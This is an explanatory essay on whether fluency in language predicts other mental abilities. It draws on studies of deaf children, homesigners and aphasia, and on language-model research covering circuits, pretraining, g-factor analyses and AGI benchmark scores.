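Other results also depend on the test. In Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), *False belief understanding in deaf children*, children with cochlear implants (devices that give deaf people some hearing) did better than chance on a false-belief task told in words but not on two tasks without words. If language merely helped children follow the story, removing the words should have made little difference or helped. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of young adults in which neither signing ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted how well they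 understood other minds. According to the review, that study's result is also doubtful, partly because the questions were probably written and some participants may have struggled to read them.

Fedorenko and colleagues and Lupyan and colleagues both accept that adults who lose language to aphasia can often still understand that other people hold false beliefs. This finding and the Nicaraguan results are what we would expect if language helped people develop this ability but was not needed afterwards. This is the clearest example of language acting as a scaffold, though the evidence comes from small groups and from tests that some fluent adults fail.

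### Exact numbers

Hyde and colleagues (2011) explain in *Spatial and numerical abilities without a complete natural language* that before children understand counting words, they can reliably tell larger groups of objects apart only by approximate number. Adults in cultures with few or no words for exact numbers also tend to approximate. But these cultures differ from others in many ways, and their members may simply have little use for exact quantities.

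Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, avoided this problem by studying four adult homesigners in Nicaragua. They had jobs and used money but had no words for numbers, according to Gizmodo's *Without language numbers make no sense*. The researchers asked them to retell picture stories in which a number mattered, such as one about ten sheep in a pen. The homesigners held up the right number of fingers for one, two or three things, but for larger groups the number was often only close.

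They had the same difficulty when they didn't have to communicate. According to Discover, they could match a stack of chips while they could see it but not after someone covered it. Nicaraguans who could hear but had no schooling did much better on the number tasks, so a lack of schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A later study by Coppola, Spaepen and Goldin-Meadow (2013) linked the pattern to two systems that people share with other animals. One keeps exact track of up to three objects, and the other estimates larger quantities. Homesigners seem to have both systems but no way to use them to represent exactly seven or twelve objects.

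Spaepen suspects that the homesigners lack exact numbers because they never memorised a list of counting words, according to a New Scientist report that Discover quoted. The gestures they invented had some grammatical structure, but this had not given them exact numbers. A person who learned to keep a tally with pebbles or written marks might manage without words. Teaching homesigners such a system would help to show whether people need language for exact numbers or only a set of symbols in a fixed order.

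This would also bear on a wider disagreement about how language contributes to thinking. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that growing up without language harms many kinds of thinking, but they attribute this mainly to the information that a child misses. They add that people deprived of language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, although some kinds of reasoning develop late. Lupyan and colleagues argue that language also gives each child ready-made abstractions, such as "seven", that very few people could invent alone.

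Baldo and her colleagues described a woman, known as Chelsea, whose case could help decide between these views. She was born with a hearing loss that nobody treated until her early thirties, when she received her first hearing aids and was first exposed to spoken and signed language. She never learned much of either. She did well on several tests of seeing and arranging shapes but poorly on those that demanded more reasoning. She had no brain damage, so a stroke can't explain her results. But the results come from only one person, who had also missed the conversations and lessons that prepare other people for such tests.

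### What this means for the two arguments

Fluent language is not sufficient for general intelligence in people. We can still reasonably expect a fluent stranger to be able to count and plan, because most fluent people can do both. But this expectation comes from long experience of people whose brains and childhoods are broadly alike, and Williams syndrome shows that it can fail even among people. The ladder argument therefore needs evidence beyond fluency that a machine has the other abilities.

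Language could play a large part in developing a child's other abilities even though it is separate from reasoning in the adult brain, so the separation alone doesn't establish the veneer argument. If children need words to understand exact numbers, or to realise that other people can be mistaken, then language contributes more to general intelligence than scans of adult brains suggest. The evidence that children need words is fairly good for exact numbers above three, weaker for false beliefs and very thin for reasoning in general.

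## In models, does learning language produce other abilities?

Language models are a useful test of whether learning language can produce other abilities, because researchers can choose everything that a neural network learns from, whereas they can't ethically keep a child away from language to see which other abilities fail to develop. Language models can do arithmetic and write computer programs as well as hold a conversation, but the source of these abilities is less clear. A model that has "learned English" may have learned only the words and grammar, or it may also have absorbed much of what people have written in English. Developers then add further training, some of which has little to do with language.

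### What a model can learn by predicting text

Lupyan and colleagues, who believe that language helps people think, make the best case that it does the same for machines. They start with the ready-made abstractions that earlier speakers left in the vocabulary. Someone who can use the word "alibi" correctly, for example, knows that a person can't be in two places at once, and that this matters when the police are looking for a culprit. Anyone who learns the word also learns how these facts are connected.

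Their other reason is a broader version of Gwern's point about arithmetic. People write about the world, so a network that gets very good at predicting text has to learn something about that world. To predict the end of "She left the ice cream in the sun, and an hour later it had", it helps to know that ice cream melts. Lupyan and colleagues cite studies in which models recovered causal links from text, which some researchers had thought nobody could learn even by passively observing the world itself. Models also pick up abilities that many researchers had considered prerequisites for learning a language, such as working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words.

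The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, suggests why a network might learn more from text than from video. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits as text, while a 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a video call, takes about 12 million. Most of the extra detail, such as what the thief looked like, is irrelevant to someone who only wants to know whether they can cycle home. A network that learns from video has to discover which details matter, whereas the author of a text has already left out most of those that don't.

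Rothschild doesn't claim that language produces these abilities by itself. A language model learns a language at the same time as it learns the information people have written in it, so its reasoning could come from the information. The same is true of children, who learn words from people who are telling them things.

### Training models without language

Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing networks that learn from language with networks that learn only from other data, by testing both on wordless versions of the same tasks. If language is unnecessary, the networks without it should do just as well. The researchers expect those networks to do well at the kinds of thinking that animals manage, often better than the networks that learn from language. But they predict that the networks without language would struggle with analogies, with a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and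 with learning a wide range of skills that have nothing to do with survival.

Rothschild thinks the AI industry has already run a version of this experiment. Networks without language can recognise faces, drive cars and play Go, but each does only one kind of thing. Only networks with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects. He says he would be proved wrong if a video model with no language training continued films in a way that showed a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's goals, or if a game-playing program picked up new video games as quickly as people do.

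The industry's experiment wasn't controlled, though. Companies build face-recognition systems to recognise faces, so it isn't surprising that they can't do anything else. Rothschild replies that companies have worked hard on programs that play many video games, and that these still need far more practice at each new game than a person does. A harder objection to answer is that text may be better training material because of what it contains, not because it is language. People write down explanations and arguments much more often than they film them.

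Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, came closer to a controlled comparison. They took a video-generation model with 5 billion weights and a language model with 4 billion. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of extra weights in each model on the same examples of new tasks, given to the video model as pictures and to the language model as text.

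One test was ARC, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to measure abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The video model solved 16.75 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 8 per cent for the language model. It also did better at four of five other games and puzzles, including Sudoku, but not at chess, which people have written a great deal about. After 100 practice examples, the video model drew an unbroken path between two points on a grid 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the language model.

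These results don't contradict Lupyan and colleagues, because all the tasks were visual. The language model had to read each grid as a string of symbols, which makes the layout harder to follow. The video model had also learned partly from language, since it was built to generate video from written descriptions.

In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a small vision network, with 18 million weights, only on ARC puzzles, without any language. The network was first trained on about 400,000 pairs of grids based on 400 puzzles, then trained for about a minute on each new puzzle's examples before answering it. It solved 54.5 per cent of the new puzzles, and several such networks combined solved 60.4 per cent, about the same as the average person.

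A network can therefore learn some abstract reasoning without any language, but this one can only solve ARC puzzles. Language models have since done much better on the same benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, verified a score of 97.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, although on a different set of puzzles. That model can also discuss history and write software. Neither experiment produced a network that had learned without language and could reason about many subjects, so Lupyan and colleagues' main prediction has not been refuted.

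### Grammar first, other skills later

Even if language models end up with many abilities, they might not get them by mastering language. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) argues that people are too quick to infer that a model can think because it uses language well. We usually make this assumption about other people, and we carry the habit over to machines. People also make the opposite mistake, and conclude from a model's bad reasoning that it doesn't know the language.

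Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to reason and act in the world. For example, the models they discuss could recognise when a sentence like "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" was well formed. But when told that the syntax had improved, the models could have trouble concluding that the semantics had improved too.

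They judged that the models of 2023 had close to human-level formal competence in English. Models even correctly treated "surprising though I know it may be" as acceptable, although a search of 7 billion sentences had found only 58 like it. Functional competence was much less consistent. GPT-4 could multiply small numbers but not large ones. Models sometimes failed to keep track of a story, and could write "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." One researcher claimed that models had mastered false-belief tests, in which, for example, an object is moved while a character is away. But when another researcher made small changes, such as having someone tell the absent character where the object had gone, the models did worse than chance.

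This verdict is now out of date in some important ways. A model that can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad has clearly overcome GPT-4's problems with arithmetic. Mahowald and colleagues accepted that a model could in principle learn much of functional competence from text, but they doubted that predicting words would be enough. They thought it more promising to combine language models with other systems for reasoning, or to encourage separate parts to develop inside a single network.

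Developers have partly followed this advice by giving models calculators and other programs. They have also trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Lupyan and colleagues compare this to inner speech, and point out that it improves performance on many tasks without new training on non-linguistic material. Rothschild likewise thinks the success of these reasoning models supports his view. Their success shows that language is useful for a machine to reason in, but not that the machine learned to reason by learning language.

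The claim about the order in which models acquire the two competences has held up better than the claim about the level they reach. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) studied this order in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* by comparing versions of RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, trained on different amounts of text. They tested what the models knew about grammar and meaning, partly with the sentence pairs of BLiMP. They also trained each model a little further on five language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table shows how long it would take someone who hears 10 million words a year to hear each amount of text.

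| Words of text | Time to hear them | What the models had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 year | About 90 per cent of the improvement in grammatical features; nearly all of subject-verb agreement |
| 100 million | 10 years | Grammar on BLiMP within 9 percentage points of people |
| 1 billion | 100 years | Most understanding tasks only now reaching their fastest improvement |
| 30 billion | 3,000 years | At most 6 points more on BLiMP; most understanding tasks still improving |

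Common sense came late as well. In one test, a model has to work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences like "The piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide." Changing "wide" to "narrow" makes "it" refer to the door, so grammar doesn't help. Scores on this test rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

The 90 per cent in the table is a share of what the best of these models learned, which was less than people know. Even that model never learned some subtle distinctions, such as that we can say "nobody ate more than two cookies" but not "nobody ate at least two cookies". The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words also involves different kinds of text. The smaller models were trained only on Wikipedia and books, while the largest was also trained on news and other web pages, which may account for some of its common sense.

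Pérez-Mayos, Ballesteros and Wanner (2021), in *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?*, also studied RoBERTa and found the same general pattern. Training on more text gave the model more knowledge of grammar overall, but did not always improve its results on each kind of construction.

*TinyStories*, by Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft (2023), showed that models with fewer than 10 million weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, can learn to write several fluent paragraphs. They trained the models on many short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written with the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. As the models got bigger, their grammar stopped improving before their ability to keep a story consistent did. However, much larger models wrote the training stories, and GPT-4 also graded the small models' writing.

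In the most recent study of this kind, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on recordings of family conversations learned some grammar but nothing measurable about how the world works. The study supports only the early part of the curve from Zhang and colleagues, who used far more text.

A model can therefore know most of the grammar of English and still lack common sense. This is a problem for the ladder argument, because formal competence alone is poor evidence of other abilities. The veneer argument gets some support, since grammar is a small part of what these models learn, measured in words of text. But the models learned some of the other skills through more of the same training, so we can't conclude that a machine that starts with language stops there.

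### Are the two competences separate inside a model?

Written tests do not separate language from thought very well. In reply to an earlier version of Mahowald and colleagues' article, *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers can test the reasoning of a person with aphasia without using words, for example by asking them to compose music. Researchers test a language model's reasoning with text, so it may fail because of how a question is worded or pass because the wording hints at the answer.

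Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at which parts of a model perform each task. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion weights that had only been pretrained. For each of ten tasks, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections that lets the model do the task almost as well as usual.

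Five tasks were formal, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" or giving the plural of an invented word like "trult". The other five were functional. In one, the model read which object was in which box and had to say what a particular box contained. In another, it had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year.

To find the circuit for the keys example, the researchers also ran the model on "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They then estimated how much the answer would change if each connection carried the signal from the second sentence instead of the first. They ranked the connections by importance and kept adding them to the circuit until it preserved at least 85 per cent of the model's performance. The measure is called faithfulness:

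*F* = (*m*<sub>C</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (*m* − *m*<sub>0</sub>).

Here *m* is the whole model's score on the original sentences, *m*<sub>C</sub> is its score when only the circuit carries the original signals, and *m*<sub>0</sub> is its score when every connection carries the altered ones. A circuit gets 1 if it does the task as well as the whole model and 0 if it is useless. The circuits contained only a few per cent of each model's connections.

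Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that are in either of them. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another. They averaged the results for each pair of tasks across the five models. The table gives the median of those averages for each type of pair:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
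|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The circuits for formal tasks shared hardly more connections with one another than with the circuits for functional tasks. If the models had something like the brain's language network, the formal circuits would share most of their connections. But the formal circuits did perform one another's tasks better, and the division between formal and functional circuits became clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

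The two measures disagree because some connections matter much more than others. Two circuits might share only a few connections and still do each other's tasks fairly well if those few are the important ones. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues consider cross-task faithfulness a good measure. They conclude that the models show some separation, but no single region for language. Even by that measure, a typical circuit could do very little of another task, including one of the same kind.

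The researchers also tested whether functional tasks overlapped with formal ones only because the questions were in English. They gave one model sums such as "25 + 3 =" and had models repeat a random token, neither of which involves grammar. The overlap with formal tasks was still low but not zero. Much of what all the circuits shared was a set of components running through every layer of the network. Researchers still dispute exactly what these components do.

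The tasks were all simple enough to answer in a word or a number, and none tested social reasoning, because the models performed too poorly on it. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones. Hanna and colleagues expect further training to mostly strengthen existing circuits, but they didn't test this.

Even if a model used entirely separate circuits for language and for its other abilities, we still wouldn't know whether learning language had produced those abilities. Brain scans of adults have the same limitation. These five models learned to track boxes and compare dates from the same pretraining that taught them grammar, whichever circuits they use. Lupyan and colleagues similarly argue that a model may diagnose patients with different mechanisms from those it uses for grammar, but it still learned most of what it knows about medicine from language.

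### Does the credit belong to pretraining or to later training?

The leading models have had much more training than the ones Hanna and colleagues studied. Their later training includes examples of good answers, some from experts, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. If the later skills come mainly from this stage, then learning to predict text contributed less to them.

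Lupyan and colleagues attribute most of models' abilities to pretraining. They accept that models need some further training for tasks like summarising a document, but say that this training is relatively small in amount and works only when the pretrained model is large enough. In 2023, van Dijk and colleagues cited early evidence that models learn most of their capabilities in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' results also support this view, because all of their models got the same kind of extra training on the understanding tasks, and those with more pretraining did better.

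There is also good evidence that later stages of training contribute to models' other abilities. Mahowald and colleagues observed that models acquire formal competence from pretraining alone, but that their functional skills often improve with further training. For example, claims that a model understands other minds often apply only to the version that has had this further training. In the worst case, the training data include the test questions. In 2025, Hanna and colleagues attributed the marked improvement in models' reasoning to intensive later training.

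A little training after pretraining can make a large difference to what a model does. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) describes preliminary tests in which models straight from pretraining could write an implausible sentence, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write an ungrammatical or truly meaningless one. They seemed to gain this ability after further training on a small set of instructions and answers, none of which involved judging grammar. This training can hardly have taught the models English, so it probably helped them use what they already knew.

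Reinforcement learning raises the same question on a larger scale. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. This training raised the model's score on a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. However, Yue and colleagues reported later that year that pretrained models given many attempts at each problem could solve at least as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning mostly made the models more likely to find solutions they could already reach. The same may not be true of later models that have had much more reinforcement learning.

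Pretraining also involves more than learning a language, because the training text includes computer code, textbooks and worked solutions to mathematical problems. If a model learns algebra from a million worked examples in that text, it would be odd to say that it learned algebra by learning English.

To settle the question, an experiment would have to vary these ingredients separately. Researchers could pretrain networks of the same size on equal amounts of different material: one on everyday conversation and fiction, one on text that also included textbooks and code, and one on material without language, such as video with no speech or captions. They could then give copies of each network no further training, instructions only, expert examples or reinforcement learning. The tests would need to cover skills absent from all of the training material. Each network would also need many attempts,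 because a model can fail to show an ability it has.

Outsiders can't do this with the leading commercial models, because the companies don't publish their training data. It would also be expensive at a realistic size, since each kind of pretraining requires training a new network.

The ladder argument would be much stronger if the networks that had read only conversation and fiction became good at mathematics after a little reinforcement learning, because they would have learned most of what they needed from ordinary language. If they improved only at the exact kinds of problem they had practised, developers would have to add each new skill separately, and we could infer very little from a model's fluency about how many skills it still lacked.

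## Do a model's strengths predict its other abilities?

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do better than average on one mental test tend to do better on the rest, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Someone who expects the same pattern in language models will take their excellent English as a sign that their other abilities are strong too.

### Why vocabulary predicts other abilities in people

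Spearman believed that a single underlying quantity, which he called *g*, accounted for the pattern. Psychologists now use "g factor" to mean the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. To estimate it, researchers give many people a range of tests and find the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this total typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores.

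A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that it doesn't help at all. As a rounded textbook figure, two different mental tests usually correlate at between 0.3 and 0.6. If *n* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the share of the variance that the total captures is

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*.

Ten tests that correlate at 0.45 therefore give a share of about half.

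Vocabulary is among the best single indicators of g. It typically correlates at 0.7 to 0.8 with the total score on a full intelligence test, and at about 0.5 with a test of abstract puzzles. Suppose both the vocabulary and puzzle tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If a woman scores 115 on vocabulary, the best guess for her puzzle score is 100 + 0.5 × 15 = 107.5. The error in that guess has a standard deviation of 15 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 13 points, so she has about a 72 per cent chance of scoring above average on the puzzles.

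People with large vocabularies have mostly worked out what words mean from conversations and books and remembered them, and have rarely studied lists. Someone who does this well will probably be good at other tasks that involve finding patterns and remembering things. Homes and schools also differ, and a child at a good school gets more practice at both words and sums.

Psychologists still disagree about what produces g. Some believe that people differ in one general capacity. Others think that each test draws on many mental processes, some of which any two tests share. Still others think that abilities help one another grow during childhood. On all three accounts, vocabulary predicts other abilities because people have similar brains and learn words in similar ways.

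Vocabulary can fail to predict other abilities when someone has acquired the words in an unusual way. In 2015 Nigel Richards, a New Zealander who didn't speak French, won the French-language world Scrabble championship after memorising the permitted words in about nine weeks. A French speaker who knew that many words could almost certainly have discussed the news, but Richards couldn't. A language model's vocabulary is also poor evidence of quick learning, because its training data may have included each word thousands of times. And since every leading model knows nearly all the words in an ordinary vocabulary test, we can't use the test to predict which of them is better at anything else.

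### Is there a g factor for language models?

Krakauer looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model like a person taking a set of tests. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the scores were missing, because developers don't run every model on every benchmark. His main analysis uses the 19 models that had scores on all five of the most common benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and doctoral-level science.

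Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. On the five main benchmarks, a single factor explained 90 per cent of the variance, much more than g, the general intelligence factor, explains in people.

Some of this is because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as ten-year-olds are better than five-year-olds at both spelling and the long jump. Krakauer therefore removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicted. The factor still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variance. He cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor that accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement, because it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to solve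 new problems.

Krakauer also compared models from different periods:

| Models | Number | Variance captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| All models with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, with the effect of release date removed | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

Krakauer thinks the factor weakened because companies stopped developing their models in the same way. In the earlier period they mostly built larger models and trained them on more text. Later, some concentrated on particular skills, such as programming or long chains of reasoning. This is plausible, but each period has only seven models. Scores on the older benchmarks were also approaching their maximum, which shrinks the differences between models and can lower the correlations by itself. For models released after September 2024, he reports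 a further fall to 64 per cent on four benchmarks. That figure comes from only four models, and he accepts that the data can't confirm a second factor.

There is something like a g factor among models, at least for written tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. A new model that does unusually well at science questions will probably do well at competition mathematics too. Nobody knows how much of this reflects a shared ability, because companies train their models on much of the same text and try to improve their scores on the same benchmarks.

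A correlation between models' scores also doesn't show how good any of them is by human standards. If three models score 70, 80 and 90 per cent on a law exam and 1, 2 and 3 per cent on a map-reading test, the correlation is perfect, but even the best model gets almost every map question wrong. Krakauer's benchmarks didn't test vision, hearing or memory of earlier conversations, so we can't use his factor to judge whether good English predicts those abilities.

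The choice of tests made a large difference in *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025). Instead of looking for a common factor, the paper plotted models' scores on ARC's abstract puzzles against their scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The models that were best at the puzzles were often not the ones people preferred. This weak relationship is not very surprising, since votes partly reflect style, but puzzle scores also didn't reliably predict performance on more practical tasks, such as picking out the names in a text.

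Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop looking for an intelligence that lies behind the scores and measure generality directly. They define it as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. For a fixed list of tasks, this is

*E* = Σ *q*<sub>t</sub> *f*<sub>t</sub>,

where *f*<sub>t</sub> is the model's score on task *t* and *q*<sub>t</sub> is the share of that task in the mix. The result depends heavily on the mix. A model that scores 95 per cent on written tasks and 20 per cent on visual ones averages 87.5 per cent if nine-tenths of the tasks are written, but 57.5 per cent if half of them are. Dhar and colleagues add that the average is not enough, because one model may fail only the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails easy ones.

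### Scoring models on ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It bases its mix of tasks on research on people, using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy with g at the top and broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it. The paper scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each, so a total of 100 would mean AGI.

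| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explaining the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving a problem in probability | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Planning a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a film after watching it | 2 | 4 |
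| Storing long-term memories | Recalling a conversation from the day before | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Finding the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | Writing down what someone says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading a passage quickly with full understanding | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 10 for reading and 10 for mathematics, but 0 for storing new memories. We would expect a person with those reading and mathematics scores to have a good memory too. The nearest human equivalent is severe amnesia. Henry Molaison lost most of his ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation and had an above-average IQ. Doctors have studied such people closely because this combination is so rare in humans, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both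 had it.

Adding up the ten scores can hide this kind of gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an ordinary average lets great strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 a 0 because one of its scores is 0. That seems too low for a system that can do so much, but its total of 57 is too high if the job depends on remembering what happened last week.

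A score of 57 also does not mean that developers have done 57 per cent of the work. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, and nobody has shown that a point for memory is as easy to gain as a point for general knowledge. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) argues that the remaining work will mostly be ordinary research and engineering. Adam Khoja, who helped to write the definition, gives a 50 per cent chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident of this.

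The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. A current model would very likely score higher, but it is hard to say by how much without a new assessment.

### Do models follow the order of childhood?

Hendrycks and colleagues also scored narrower skills, and some of these have a rough counterpart in childhood. The ages below are approximate.

| Skill | When children usually acquire it | GPT-5's score |
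|---|---|---|
| Remembering what happened yesterday | 3–4 years | 0 out of 10 for storing memories |
| Hearing whether invented words rhyme | 4–5 years | 0 out of 1 for telling speech sounds apart |
| Understanding that someone can be mistaken | 4–5 years | 2 out of 2 |
| Turning or folding shapes in the mind | From about 5, improving for years | 0 out of 2 for visual reasoning |
| Reading and writing | From 5–7 years | 10 out of 10 |
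| Working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | Improves into adolescence | 0 out of 1 |
| Calculus | 17–18 years | 2 out of 2 |

GPT-5 had learned calculus but couldn't reliably do things that many children manage before they start school. If it were developing as the ladder argument describes, it would have mastered every skill that people learn by a certain age and none that they learn later. However, some of its failures were on tasks that many adults also find hard, such as working out a sorting rule when nobody tells them that it has changed.

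These are scores for finished models. A model might still acquire its skills in a childlike order during training, even if its final mix of skills is unlike a child's. Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, tested this on Pythia, a family of eight models whose developers had saved copies at 154 points during training. They gave the copies tests of grammar (BLiMP), number, concepts and reasoning. The reasoning test was a version of Raven's matrices, in which people work out the pattern in a grid of shapes and choose the missing one. Pythia takes only text as input, so the researchers described each shape by numbers for its type, size and colour.

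Pythia's grammar improved most between 250 million and 7 billion tokens of training, and its reasoning between 1 billion and 20 billion. Children also learn most of their grammar before they get good at reasoning puzzles. But Pythia's two periods overlap, and Shah and colleagues describe the match with children as weak. Pythia was the only model family with copies saved often enough during training for this comparison, so the order of its training text could partly explain why grammar improved first.

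The final scores are more useful for judging whether grammar predicts reasoning. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, scored 72 per cent on grammar and only 19 per cent on the matrix puzzles. The largest, with 12 billion weights, scored 83 per cent on grammar and 76 per cent on the puzzles. The two models differed by 11 points in grammar and 57 in reasoning, so a model could have fairly good grammar and still fail most of the matrix puzzles.

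### Expert work and children's puzzles

Models' mix of abilities has become stranger as they have improved at expert work. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, some of which could take a specialist weeks. When Epoch released the set in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 the technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43. But even a much smaller rise in fourteen months would have been remarkable.

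METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's January 2026 table gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, although a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current collection has too few tasks that long.

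A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that a model can replace someone for two working days. It will fail half of the tasks that take people that long, and most of METR's tasks involve software, where a computer can often check the result. In July 2025, METR found that horizons were roughly 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. An employer can take the ability to use a screen for granted in a programmer who has completed a 16-hour project, but not in a model.

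Some people have inferred general intelligence from achievements like these. At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. A mathematician who could do what Astra does would certainly have general intelligence, but that inference relies on what we know about mathematicians.

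Models that do very well on language tests can do worse on other tasks. In 2025 researchers gave versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek tests that psychologists use to track how children's reasoning develops. All four had perfect scores for language, and ChatGPT and Gemini did at least as well as university students at mathematics and reasoning about causes. But all four did worse on spatial tasks, and on reasoning tasks when they saw the same pictures that children see. Their scores recovered when the researchers presented the pictures so that the models could analyse them step by step.

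Few people would find a picture puzzle easier as a list of numbers, but the recovery suggests that the models could often find a rule once they had the necessary information, and had trouble getting it from an image. GPT-4's results fit this explanation. It solved 82 per cent of the matrices that Shah and colleagues had turned into numbers, yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for discovering rules. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

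The KiVA (Kid-inspired Visual Analogies) benchmark separates seeing a change from reasoning about it. Eunice Yiu and her colleagues showed children aged three to five, adults and several models an object before and after a change, such as one toy becoming two or a toy turning on its side. They asked what had changed, then how, and finally what the same change would do to a new object. Models could usually say what had changed, such as the number of toys, but they were much worse at saying how it had changed and at applying the rule. The children did well at all three stages. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, had more trouble with number, rotation and reflection than with colour and size.

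Both of these studies used older models. BabyVision, a benchmark from January 2026, tests basic visual skills, such as following a tangled line or spotting the one shape that differs, while relying on language as little as possible. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 50 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for adults, and did worse than six-year-olds on a subset of the questions. Models of the same generation could already answer most doctoral-level science questions.

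### Are the weaknesses shrinking?

Most of these abilities are improving, though at very different rates. GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4 across the ten abilities, and 17 of those points came from reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Since then, Astra has scored 62.7 per cent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 under the benchmark's standard conditions, so models have probably also improved at working out hidden rules. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 at storing memories or retrieving knowledge without inventing facts, and it was no faster.

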